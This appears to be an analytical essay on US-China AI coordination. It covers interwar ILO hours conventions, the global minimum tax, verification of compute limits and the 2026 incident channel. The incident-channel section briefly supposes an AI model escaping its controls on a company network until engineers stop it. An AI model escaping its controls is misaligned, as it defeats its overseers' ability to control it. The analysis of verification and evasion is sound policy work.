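The convention came into force in June 1921, after two states had ratified it, and it bound only those that had. A government that ratified early therefore took the risk that its competitors would not follow. Some avoided the risk by making their ratification conditional. Hansard (1938), the official record of the British Parliament, lists the four conditions still outstanding that year:

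| Country | Its ratification would take effect once these had also ratified |
|---|---|
| **France** | Germany and Britain |
| **Italy** | Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland |
| **Austria** | Europe's main industrial states in the ILO, and the neighbours Austria traded with |
| **Latvia** | Any three of the main industrial states |

In theory, conditional ratification solves a prisoner's dilemma. France would not be bound unless Britain was, so Britain had to choose between a limit on both countries and a limit on neither. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers the limit on both. The method works only if states keep their promises, and it cannot help in a deadlock. It also lets one state delay several others. The French and Italian conditions both named Britain, and The Spectator (March 1929) described a German promise to ratify as waiting on Britain too.

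### Why Britain held back

The British government's stated reasons concerned overtime and had little to do with foreign competition. According to Hansard (1921), the labour minister, Thomas Macnamara, told Parliament that Britain already had a normal working week of 48 hours and a shorter average working day than most other countries. Railway workers had a guaranteed 48-hour week, but many also worked every second or third Sunday at special rates. Unions and employers in other industries had their own overtime agreements, and Macnamara did not want to override them by law.

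Macnamara also rejected a proposal to ratify with reservations, because the convention would lose much of its value if every country added its own exceptions. The government instead asked the ILO for a more flexible text.

Of the other five Washington conventions, Britain agreed to ratify the four that British law already covered, on employment exchanges, women's night work, child labour and young people's night work. It refused to ratify the fifth, on maternity, which would have conflicted with its existing insurance scheme.

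Competition mattered to some British politicians. In May 1925 the House of Commons rejected a bill for a 48-hour week by 223 votes to 128. The news report *Forty-Eight Hour Week* records that Reginald Clarry, a Conservative opponent, argued that the bill would cause unemployment and that the international convention on working hours could work only if countries legislated simultaneously. According to Hansard, the minister William Joynson-Hicks said in a debate on ILO conventions that the government must "put the interests of British commerce and trade first", despite an appeal for international agreement.

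Clarry's objection was an argument for negotiating simultaneous ratification, and the governments came close to negotiating it. The British, French, German and Belgian labour ministers met in Berne in September 1924 to discuss their difficulties with the convention. But in Hansard's *Hours of Labour Washington Convention* (1925), the next British labour minister, Arthur Steel-Maitland, said it was not the right time to approach France and Germany about ratifying together.

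A further conference in London in 1926 dealt with the meaning of "hours of work", among other things. The definition mattered because a country that did not count half an hour's preparation each day could report a 48-hour week when its staff were at work for 51 hours over six days. According to Hansard (1931), the governments had not negotiated further on the point five years later.

France kept its offer open. In February 1927 an MP told the Commons that the French government had just decided to apply the convention if Britain did too. The minister gave no commitment in reply (Hansard, 1927). In 1929 Steel-Maitland told the ILO's governing body that Britain still opposed ratifying the convention in its existing form. One MP had argued that Britain's refusal deterred other countries (Hansard, 1926), and the French condition makes that believable. But that condition also included Germany,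 so British ratification alone would not have been enough.

### Shorter hours without the treaty

Ratifications came slowly. The figures below combine the 1938 list with ministers' answers in Hansard (1925), Hansard (1928) and Hansard's *Washington Hours Convention* (1930).

| | Full ratifications | Conditional ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| **April 1925** | 5 | 2 |
| **June 1928** | 8 | 4 |
| **November 1930** | 9 | 5 |
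| **March 1938** | 18 | 4 |

The 18 included Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia and India, but not Britain, Germany, Japan or the United States.

The eight-hour day spread much faster than the convention. Hansard's *International Labour Conventions*, a reply from the 1920s, lists more than a dozen European countries that had passed eight-hour laws of varying scope since the end of the First World War, including France, Italy, Austria and Latvia. These governments had limited hours at home while their competitors remained free to refuse the convention, but they had not promised to keep those limits.

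This weakens the claim in the ILO's preamble. Fear of competitors made governments reluctant to bind themselves by treaty, but many acted alone anyway. The convention may still have influenced national laws, since it gave unions a standard to campaign for. A century later the eight-hour day still largely defined working life in Europe, according to Eurofound's *100 years of 8-hour working days* (2019).

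### Forty hours to fight unemployment

The Depression gave governments a reason to go further. The ILO's *Convention (No. 47) Concerning the Reduction of Hours of Work* (1935) cites the many millions out of work through no fault of their own and the wish to let workers share in "rapid technical progress". Supporters hoped shorter hours would spread the available work among more people.

A factory that needs 4,800 hours of work a week can employ 100 people for 48 hours each or 120 people for 40. But the convention also endorsed the principle that workers' living standards should not fall. If weekly pay stays the same, the shorter week raises the wage bill by 20 per cent. If wages are a quarter of all costs, total costs rise by 5 per cent, an increase that a foreign competitor keeping the longer week does not face.

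Only one state had ratified the forty-hour week convention by 1948, compared with 25 for the eight-hour convention, according to an official *List of Conventions Giving Number of Ratifications of Each Convention*. The forty-hour convention did not come into force until 1957. The Soviet Union, whose planned economy had less to fear from foreign competitors, and countries that once belonged to it make up at least half the parties listed in the UK Parliament's *Convention concerning the Reduction of Hours of Work to Forty a Week*.

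Neither the United States nor China ratified the Forty-Hour Week Convention of 1935, but both adopted a forty-hour week. An American law of 1938 phased in overtime pay for work beyond forty hours, and China introduced a forty-hour week in 1995. In practice, some companies exceed it. Dasdan describes the "996" schedule at some Chinese companies, from nine in the morning to nine at night six days a week, and notes that some American start-ups have copied it.

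Countries with very different working hours also continue to trade with one another. Dasdan cites OECD figures for 2024 in which countries' average hours per worker ranged from about 1,330 to over 2,200 a year. Part-time work explains some of the difference, and workers with shorter hours may produce more per hour or accept lower annual pay. Even so, the figures suggest that competition does not force every country to the same standard.

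Shorter hours are an imperfect guide to limits on automation, however. A country that cuts hours after productivity rises takes part of the gain as free time, while one that keeps firms from automating gives up some of the gain, so it may lose more by acting alone.

### A tax that reaches states outside the agreement

The global minimum tax on company profits gives states a stronger reason to join than the ILO could. In October 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country where they operate.

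Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. If we ignore an allowance for payroll and physical assets, the group owes a further €10 million. The rules settle who can collect it:

1. The country where the group earned the profit has the first claim, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country does not collect the money, the parent company's country can.
3. If the parent's country does not collect it either, other countries where the group operates can share it, according to the group's staff and physical assets in each. This is the backstop.

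The group pays €15 million in every case, so the low-tax country can no longer attract it with a 5 per cent rate. If the country does not raise its own tax, other governments collect €10 million of that sum.

An older ILO convention, the Equality of Treatment Convention of 1925, used a milder version of the same idea. It gave foreign workers injured in industrial accidents the same compensation as local workers, but only if their own country had also ratified the convention. It became the most widely ratified ILO convention of the interwar years.

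| Agreement | What a state loses by staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight-hour day, 1919** | Nothing | 18 full ratifications by 1938 |
| **Accident compensation, 1925** | Its citizens' right to equal treatment abroad | 35 ratifications between the wars |
| **Forty-hour week, 1935** | Nothing | One ratification by 1948 |
| **Minimum profit tax, 2021** | Tax revenue, which other states can collect | Wide adoption, but an exemption for American groups |

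The accident convention also required little of the countries that joined and built on existing agreements between pairs of countries, so the penalty for staying out cannot explain all of its success.

The American exemption shows the limits of the backstop. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the 2021 agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered higher taxes on investors from countries that applied the backstop to American companies. In June the other members of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, accepted an exemption in principle, and Congress dropped the threatened tax. In January 2026 the countries in the OECD-led negotiations agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from both the parent-country rule and the backstop, citing the United States' own minimum taxes. These groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that have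 them.

The backstop was meant to make it expensive for a country to refuse to take part. It does so for a small tax haven, but the United States could threaten to impose costs on the countries that enforced it.

China has neither led nor openly opposed the global minimum tax. It supported the 2021 agreement, but by the end of 2025 mainland China had not introduced the top-up taxes, although Hong Kong had. Other countries can still collect top-up tax on a Chinese group's lightly taxed profits abroad, so the delay does not fully protect Chinese companies from the tax.

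### Consequences for a shared automation tax

A similar backstop could support a shared automation tax. If one country did not charge a multinational for replacing its staff with AI, other countries where the company operates could collect the charge. But this would not cover a clothing factory in Guangdong with no offices abroad, so importing countries would still need a charge at the border.

The minimum tax also starts from company accounts, which auditors already check, whereas no accounting standard defines an automated task. The dispute over "hours of work", which are far easier to count than automated tasks, suggests that the lack of a definition could cause a lot of trouble.

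A larger problem is that the United States and China are the two countries best able to demand exemptions. If both got them, the tax would leave out economies that produce about two-fifths of the world's output. A backstop might therefore bring smaller countries into a US-Chinese arrangement, but it probably could not force either power to join.

They could instead borrow the French method. Each legislature could pass a tax that took effect only when the other country's did, so neither would have to move first. If one country refused, the other would lose only time. The two governments would first need to agree on what counted as an equivalent tax. Both would also have to want mutual restraint on deployment, and there is little sign of that in their current policies, which promote adoption.

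### Exchange between rivals

Governments can learn from each other's employment policies without agreeing on a common rule. The ILO collected labour statistics and compared social policies from its earliest years, including those of non-members. Its inquiry into unemployment after the First World War covered the United States, which did not join until 1934. The ILO also opened a section on Soviet Russia in 1920.

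The value of such exchange depends on the information each government supplies. After the Nazis took power, Germany announced its withdrawal from the ILO but remained in contact. The ILO had to accept that all its information on German social policy would come through Joseph Goebbels's Propaganda Ministry. German officials shared information that made their work and leisure programmes look good. China's suspension of its youth unemployment figures in 2023 was a much milder case, but it raises the same concern about whether governments will disclose bad news.

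The closest Cold War precedent is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna founded in 1972 by scientific organisations from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries. It was easier for rivals to take part because the members were these organisations rather than governments. In the late 1980s its researchers studied how computer-controlled manufacturing was spreading in eastern and western countries and how it affected employment.

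Rivalry still interfered with the institute's work. The Reagan administration ended official American support in 1982, and a private American academy took over the country's membership. The institute influenced policy most clearly in another field, air pollution, where European governments used its computer model to negotiate cuts in sulphur emissions in the early 1990s. They needed common figures because they were already bargaining over how much each country would cut. Governments had no similar negotiations over automation in which to use the manufacturing research.

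### What governments exchange now

Several international bodies discuss AI and work, though the United States and China do not both belong to all of them.

| Body | United States | China | Work on AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ILO** | Member | Member | A 2025 estimate that one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI |
| **G20, a group of large economies** | Member | Member | Principles of 2019 that ask governments to prepare for changes in the labour market |
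| **APEC, a Pacific economic forum** | Member | Member | A 2025 initiative on AI innovation, skills and infrastructure |
| **BRICS, a group of emerging economies** | Not a member | Member | Labour ministers' talks on AI and the future of work in 2025 |
| **OECD, a group of mostly rich countries** | Member | Not a member | Comparative research, and AI principles that cover workers' transitions |

A country that belongs to a group does not always take part in it. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. When it took over the group's presidency for 2026, it chose deregulation, energy and new technology as its themes.

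None of the principles or initiatives in the table penalises a government that ignores it, and it is hard to trace any American or Chinese employment measure to one. The United States could have ordered more retraining, and China could have encouraged notice periods, without the two governments meeting. The principles and initiatives may influence policy more slowly, by giving officials common definitions and examples to copy.

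The US-China dialogue of 2026 has not made up for this, since the results officials have described concern incidents, misuse and military decisions, not employment. In 2024 the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) in Washington suggested that the two countries begin with less sensitive work, such as helping developing countries prepare for possible disruption from AI. It cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, and argued that poorer countries often lack the means to respond. Such a project would let American and Chinese officials compare policies without having to defend their own countries' records. But the two governments would also be competing, because each wants developing countries to buy its AI.

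### Why cheap exchange gets so little effort

A country risks little by sharing its transition policies with a rival, since they reveal no military secrets. Suppose the United States and China each test five retraining schemes, and one scheme in five works. Each country can expect to find one working scheme alone, or two for the same money if they test different schemes and share the results. Even a government that cares about its position relative to its rival loses nothing if both sides benefit equally.

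The benefits of a dialogue are also modest, which helps explain the neglect. A scheme that relies on China's state-owned companies to hire graduates would be hard to copy in the United States. Each government can already read much of the other's research without offering anything in return. The payroll evidence on young American workers, for example, is public.

Exchanging the results of labour programmes also lacks a powerful sponsor. Labour ministries run retraining and unemployment insurance, but finance and security officials lead the talks between Washington and Beijing, and they have more urgent business because no crisis follows if the two sides fail to compare training schemes. Officials may also prefer not to reveal that an expensive programme failed, although a foreign government is least likely to find such failures in print and could save the most money by learning about them.

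## Could either side check what the other is doing?

For an agreement to last, each country must be able to notice a breach in time to respond. A large training run is the easiest breach to notice, because it needs buildings, electricity and thousands of specialised chips. Ordinary business use of AI is much harder to monitor, and a military decision that skips human approval may leave no outward sign.

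### Finding the chips

A country would break a limit on the pace of AI development by training a model with more computing power than the agreement allows, so inspectors would look for the chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that outsiders can detect, count and withhold chips, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

New chips are the easiest to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

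Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for. If a frontier training run takes 100,000 chips, a million would be enough for ten runs, though they are probably spread among many owners.

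A satellite can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment, and electricity records can reveal its constant demand. Both signs are weaker at smaller sites. The table gives size as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Chips at the site | Power | What a satellite could see | How many sites look similar in electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of that size | At least several hundred data centres |
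| **1,000** | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of ordinary businesses |

The 10 MW threshold comes from one study, in which a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Obtaining electricity records requires the cooperation of the other country's power companies, and Dasdan points out that a government could attribute heavy use to cryptocurrency mining or scientific computing.

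### Checking what the chips are doing

Most AI chips can both train new models and run existing ones, so inspectors who find a data centre still need to find out which it is doing. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt frontier AI development, says inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately.

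To check how an operator uses the chips, inspectors could require it to log every job, then rerun a random sample on computers that both countries trust. If 1 per cent of the logged jobs were false and inspectors reran 200, they would have an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one. But this works only if the log is complete, and an operator could leave a banned training run out of it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring devices on the data centre's network to close that gap. The devices would record a short code for all the data passing through. The code reveals nothing by itself, but it lets the operator prove later that it has handed over the original data. The two countries would then run their checks in a jointly built data centre, where neither could read the other's secrets.

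In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought network devices might take only months to design and install, while new security features inside chips would take several years to spread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that the more effective methods need at least two years of development.

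That work has begun on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which reruns computations from a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat its equipment and publish the failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, and a test on one rack does not prove that the method works on 100,000 chips. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers including Jeffrey Ding, still called for more research and testing to find arrangements both countries could accept, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

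A country can offer a cruder check today by switching off its chips and letting its rival's inspectors confirm that they stay off. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats this as a last resort because the country would also lose the income from running existing models.

### Ways round the checks

More efficient training lets a country build the same model with fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A banned model that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. The site might then become too small for satellites to spot before the better inspection methods were ready.

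Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general and have inspectors interview researchers about their work. Few people can advance the frontier of AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them secretly. The interviews would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

A developer can also split a training run across sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have the computing power of one site with 10,000, but from above each looks like a supermarket. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. It cites research in which the links between sites carried about a hundredth of the usual data, which weakens proposals to prevent large runs by limiting those links. If the trend continues, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a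 decade. Harack and colleagues assume that split training will work well and still expect verification to be possible, but inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

Finally, a government could hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be hard to hide but cannot rule it out, and they do not examine how the United States and China would verify each other's inspections. Military data centres are a particular problem because each country has legitimate secrets there. Whistleblowers could expose a hidden site, though a small site has fewer employees who might talk.

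Inspectors also need to find a banned training run before it finishes. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a government promised to delete a finished model, its rival could not confirm that no copies remained.

### Limiting AI that is already in use

An agreement on the pace of deployment would have to cover millions of firms. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, so a company could break a limit on office automation with equipment that fits in a cupboard. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small installations can together use as much computing power as one very large data centre, while each is too small to attract attention.

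Downloadable weights make such a limit even harder to enforce. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once, but after it publishes the weights, users have copies that neither the company nor a government can recall. A government can still order cloud companies to stop offering the model and fine businesses that use it. Since almost all Chinese models are downloadable, Beijing could not withdraw them from American firms even if both governments wanted it to. An agreement could delay the use of future models much more easily than reverse the use of those already published.

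The overall effect of deployment is easier to observe. The ADP study measured changes in young people's employment from payroll records, without inspecting any servers. Household surveys can show how many people use AI at work, and tax records can show how much firms pay for it. But a rival would usually depend on figures from the government it was checking, which could delay or withhold them. The figures also depend on how adoption is defined, so China's official figures of 30 and 80 per cent could support opposite conclusions about whether it had kept a promise to slow down.

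Governments would therefore do better to promise a law than an outcome:

| Promise | How the other country could check | How a government could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **A tax on AI sales at an agreed rate** | Read the law and compare the revenue with AI companies' sales | Return the money through subsidies |
| **Ninety days' notice before AI replaces a worker** | Read the law, follow court cases and ask its own companies' local branches | Let employers give other reasons for dismissals |
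| **A limit on the share of tasks that firms automate** | No reliable method, since nobody has an agreed way to count tasks | Choose a convenient definition |

If AI companies sold $100 billion of services in a country with a 3 per cent tax on those sales, the treasury should collect $3 billion. If the treasury reported only $1 billion, the other government would have good reason to ask about the rest. A rule requiring notice before dismissal is harder to check with national figures, but dismissed workers know whether they received notice, and some will complain publicly.

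Enforcement is the weak point of both promises. Dasdan cites research on labour treaties in which governments publicly endorse a standard but enforce it loosely to attract investment. But a rival could discover loose enforcement of a tax within a year or two, while it might never find a secret data centre.

### Human approval leaves little trace

The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026, that humans should be involved in major military decisions, would be very hard to check. Suppose two identical drones attack two ships, one after an officer approved the attack and the other after software chose the target by itself. The wreckage would look the same, and a government accused of breaking its word could create an approval record afterwards.

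A drone's behaviour in battle only partly shows how it is controlled. Dasdan cites an estimate that radio jamming or distance causes about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones in Ukraine to fail, which gives both armies a reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. If a drone keeps chasing its target after losing its radio link, observers can tell that software is steering it, but not whether a person chose the target beforehand. By late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could do this, while Ukraine's stated policy kept final decisions with people.

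A rival could learn more by inspecting the software, but the inspection would expose the weapon's weaknesses, and the owner could install a different version the next day. Harack and colleagues rate the possibility of verifying compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work.

Nuclear command is even more secret. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise to leave launch decisions to humans. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating those decisions. A weaker state that was losing ground might find such a system attractive.

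### Is AI harder to control than earlier weapons?

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in eight respects, and concludes that AI is less favourable for coordination in most of them. The ratings are Dasdan's own judgements:

| | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic value** | Limited and mainly military | High and mainly military | Extreme, both military and economic |
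| **Overlap of military and economic motives** | Small, despite large civilian industries | Small, despite civilian power stations | Almost complete |
| **Separating civilian from military work** | Difficult | Difficult, but enrichment is partly observable | Impossible |
| **Verification** | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Materials are observable | Difficult, though large computing sites are partly observable |
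| **Effect on reputation** | Strong taboo | Both stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| **Substitutes** | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| **Barriers to entry** | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and use |
| **Time to agree on controls** | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less |

The judgement on verification is too pessimistic for large training runs. A 10 MW data centre is much easier to find than a small biological laboratory, and governments agreed to a treaty against biological weapons that has no inspection system. Dasdan acknowledges that the lack of inspections has made the treaty less effective.

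Chemical weapons inspections also have a serious gap. Inspectors visit declared factories, but a country that suspects a hidden one must formally accuse its owner to obtain a "challenge inspection". AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, notes that countries have not requested these inspections when a great power protected the suspect. They would probably be just as reluctant if the suspect were itself a great power. AMC Insights proposes that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no country has to make an accusation.

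Dasdan considers the inseparability of civilian and military AI the most important barrier. This is persuasive for a general ban on military AI, because the same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army. But a limit on training runs could cover every run above a certain size, so inspectors would not need to know what each run was for. The country would then also give up civilian benefits, as Dasdan points out. A rule that an officer must approve a nuclear launch avoids that drawback, because nuclear launches have no civilian use. Inseparability is therefore a much larger obstacle to broad limits than to narrow ones.

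### When imperfect checks are enough

Inspectors do not need to catch every breach if cheating brings only a small advantage. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each state, and its collapse would leave each with 4. A cheating state gets 10 plus a gain *g* if nobody notices, but only 4 if its rival catches it and ends the agreement. On average, a state does better by complying once the chance of detection exceeds *g*/(*g* + 6).

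| Gain from secret cheating, *g* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | 8% |
| **2** | 25% |
| **6** | 50% |
| **54** | 90% |

Weak inspections may deter a state from a hidden training run that would put it only a few weeks ahead, but even good inspections may fail if the run could give it a decisive advantage. People who disagree about how much a small lead matters will therefore also disagree about how much verification an agreement needs.

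Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If satellites, purchase records and whistleblowers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a site, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one of them would expose it. The combined chance would be lower if the same trick could defeat several methods. For example, putting the chips in a bunker inside an army base might hide them from satellites and frighten potential whistleblowers.

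More sensitive monitoring can also produce false alarms. If an honest state faced a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one within ten years would be 40 per cent. An agreement that ended at the first alarm would probably not last, so the two sides would need a way to ask questions and inspect the site before they retaliated.

Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. A state might gain little from a small secret training run and still lose control of the model it produced. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. If dangerous models needed 100,000 chips and inspectors could reliably find sites with 10,000, a ban on larger sites would leave a tenfold margin. Even at the slowest estimated rate of progress in training efficiency, that margin would last only about two years, so the two governments would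 have to keep lowering the limit and finding smaller sites.

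## What US-China talks produced, and what held them back

By early December 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times that year. Their governments had set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the third meeting, Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails", which neither government has defined in public. The two governments were still far from negotiating over inspections.

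### Beijing in May, Washington in September

The first meeting, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, opened the way to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In an optimistic reading published by Fudan University (2026), the summit helped move AI into a more practical framework for talks. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion, examined the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the presidents discussed guardrails in May but signed nothing, and that by mid-September the AI chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not moving.

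The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May visit describes the two countries' shared aim as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms-control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither nuclear power would gain by striking first. The presidents seem to use it more loosely, to mean a rivalry with fewer surprises. Beijing has since described the AI dialogue as part of building that relationship, as Xinhua's Japanese service reported in September.

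Formal talks began only in September. A Reuters story of 4 September, relayed by the Chinese-language site 华侨网, said they would be the first official talks on AI in Trump's second term if they went ahead. They took place during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, but these terms reveal little about what officials said. Stan reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

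Holding the AI talks alongside trade consultations brought in officials with the authority to make deals, but it also tied the talks to an unrelated dispute. If the trade truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could stop too, even though the danger from an AI accident would be no smaller.

On 24 September, the day Xi came to the White House, Trump lowered expectations by writing on social media that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him adding that China held the same position. But Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control during the same visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump may have misjudged Xi's position, or he may have meant only that neither of them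 wanted binding rules.

The two governments published their results a day or two later:

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
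| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints it beside the American one. The two match closely apart from the name and one preposition, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. Xinhua also reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officers could use the contacts it establishes if a drone attacked without orders, though the memorandum is not specific to AI.

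The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Beijing's text does not use the term. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American name change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" and "AI" to mean the same thing, so the difference causes no trouble for now. But researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. A later administration could read the American text in that sense and argue that a fault in an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and that it had no duty to report it.

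### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The channel is the most concrete result of the year, and Bessent pushed for it in the talks before the summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover these points, who would staff the channel, or what would follow an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. The governments may have settled more in private.

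The threshold affects how useful the alerts are. Suppose AI systems in one country cause 1,000 incidents a year, and ten of them could lead to an international crisis. A low threshold might flag nine of the ten but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The other country would then receive almost 60 alerts a year, about one in seven of them important, and its officials might stop treating them as urgent. A stricter threshold that flagged six of the dangerous incidents and 1 per cent of the harmless ones would reduce the total to about 16, but four dangerous incidents would go unreported.

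A government also needs a reason to send the warning. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Warning Beijing would embarrass Washington. Suppose that if Washington stayed silent and Beijing mistook the intrusion for an attack, the crisis would do Washington 20 times as much harm as the embarrassment. Washington would then do better to send the warning if the chance of that mistake were above 5 per cent. Rivals can agree to such a channel because it doesn't require trust or goodwill.

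Governments probably won't use the channel to report close calls that stay inside one company. If a model escapes its controls on the company's own network and engineers stop it, the rival will never notice, so the government gains nothing by reporting it, and a report would reveal what the model can do. Yet these close calls are the best early evidence about loss of control. A government that wants them reported needs a separate agreement, or domestic laws that make companies publish them.

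CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports analysts' view that the summit produced no major breakthrough but created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. That is a fair assessment of the text, but neither government has described the people and procedures the groups would need to do this.

### Did the November round take place?

The public record does not settle when the US-China dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend. In the weeks after the summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that it was willing to continue the dialogue. But on 8 October its spokesperson, Mao Ning, answered neither question and referred them to the Chinese department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻, a financial news site.

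On 10 November, American officials gave different accounts of the talks. Bessent said the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). He said each side had heard the other's perspective and the matter was "still a work in progress".

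EconoTimes still described the round as due on 17 November. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a notice for a discussion on 23 November, does not mention a completed round either. No announcement seems to have followed by early December. Officials could have met quietly, or the governments could decide to count the technical conversations or the presidents' discussion in Shenzhen as the round. The American wording, "by November", would make that especially easy.

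If the round did slip, a few weeks' delay would do little harm in itself. The lack of public information is a bigger problem for outsiders trying to judge whether the dialogue works, because they can't tell an exchange with no published agenda, date or list of participants from one that never happened.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting lasted about an hour. Besides AI, the presidents had trade, farm goods, oil shipments, Iran, Taiwan and drug enforcement to discuss. If they had divided the time evenly, AI would have received less than ten minutes, including interpretation.

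Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance. This was still a change from September, when he had wanted to leave the subject alone. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

China's official account differs in emphasis. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's English report, which includes Xi's appeal for human control of AI and Trump's call for stronger cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The report keeps Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence", but does not mention any guardrails.

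| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **"Minimum guardrails"** | Agreed, but undefined | Not mentioned |
| **Humans in military decisions** | Agreed, in several wordings | Not mentioned |
| **AI under human control** | Not Trump's emphasis | Xi's call to both countries |
| **Further cooperation on AI** | Both presidents strongly interested | Xi wants coordination on security risks, Trump wants cooperation |
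| **Chip controls** | H200 remains the best chip China may buy | Not mentioned |

Beijing's silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because its published summary is evidently selective. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the summary also left out the trade truce and China's farm purchases, both of which China had already agreed to.

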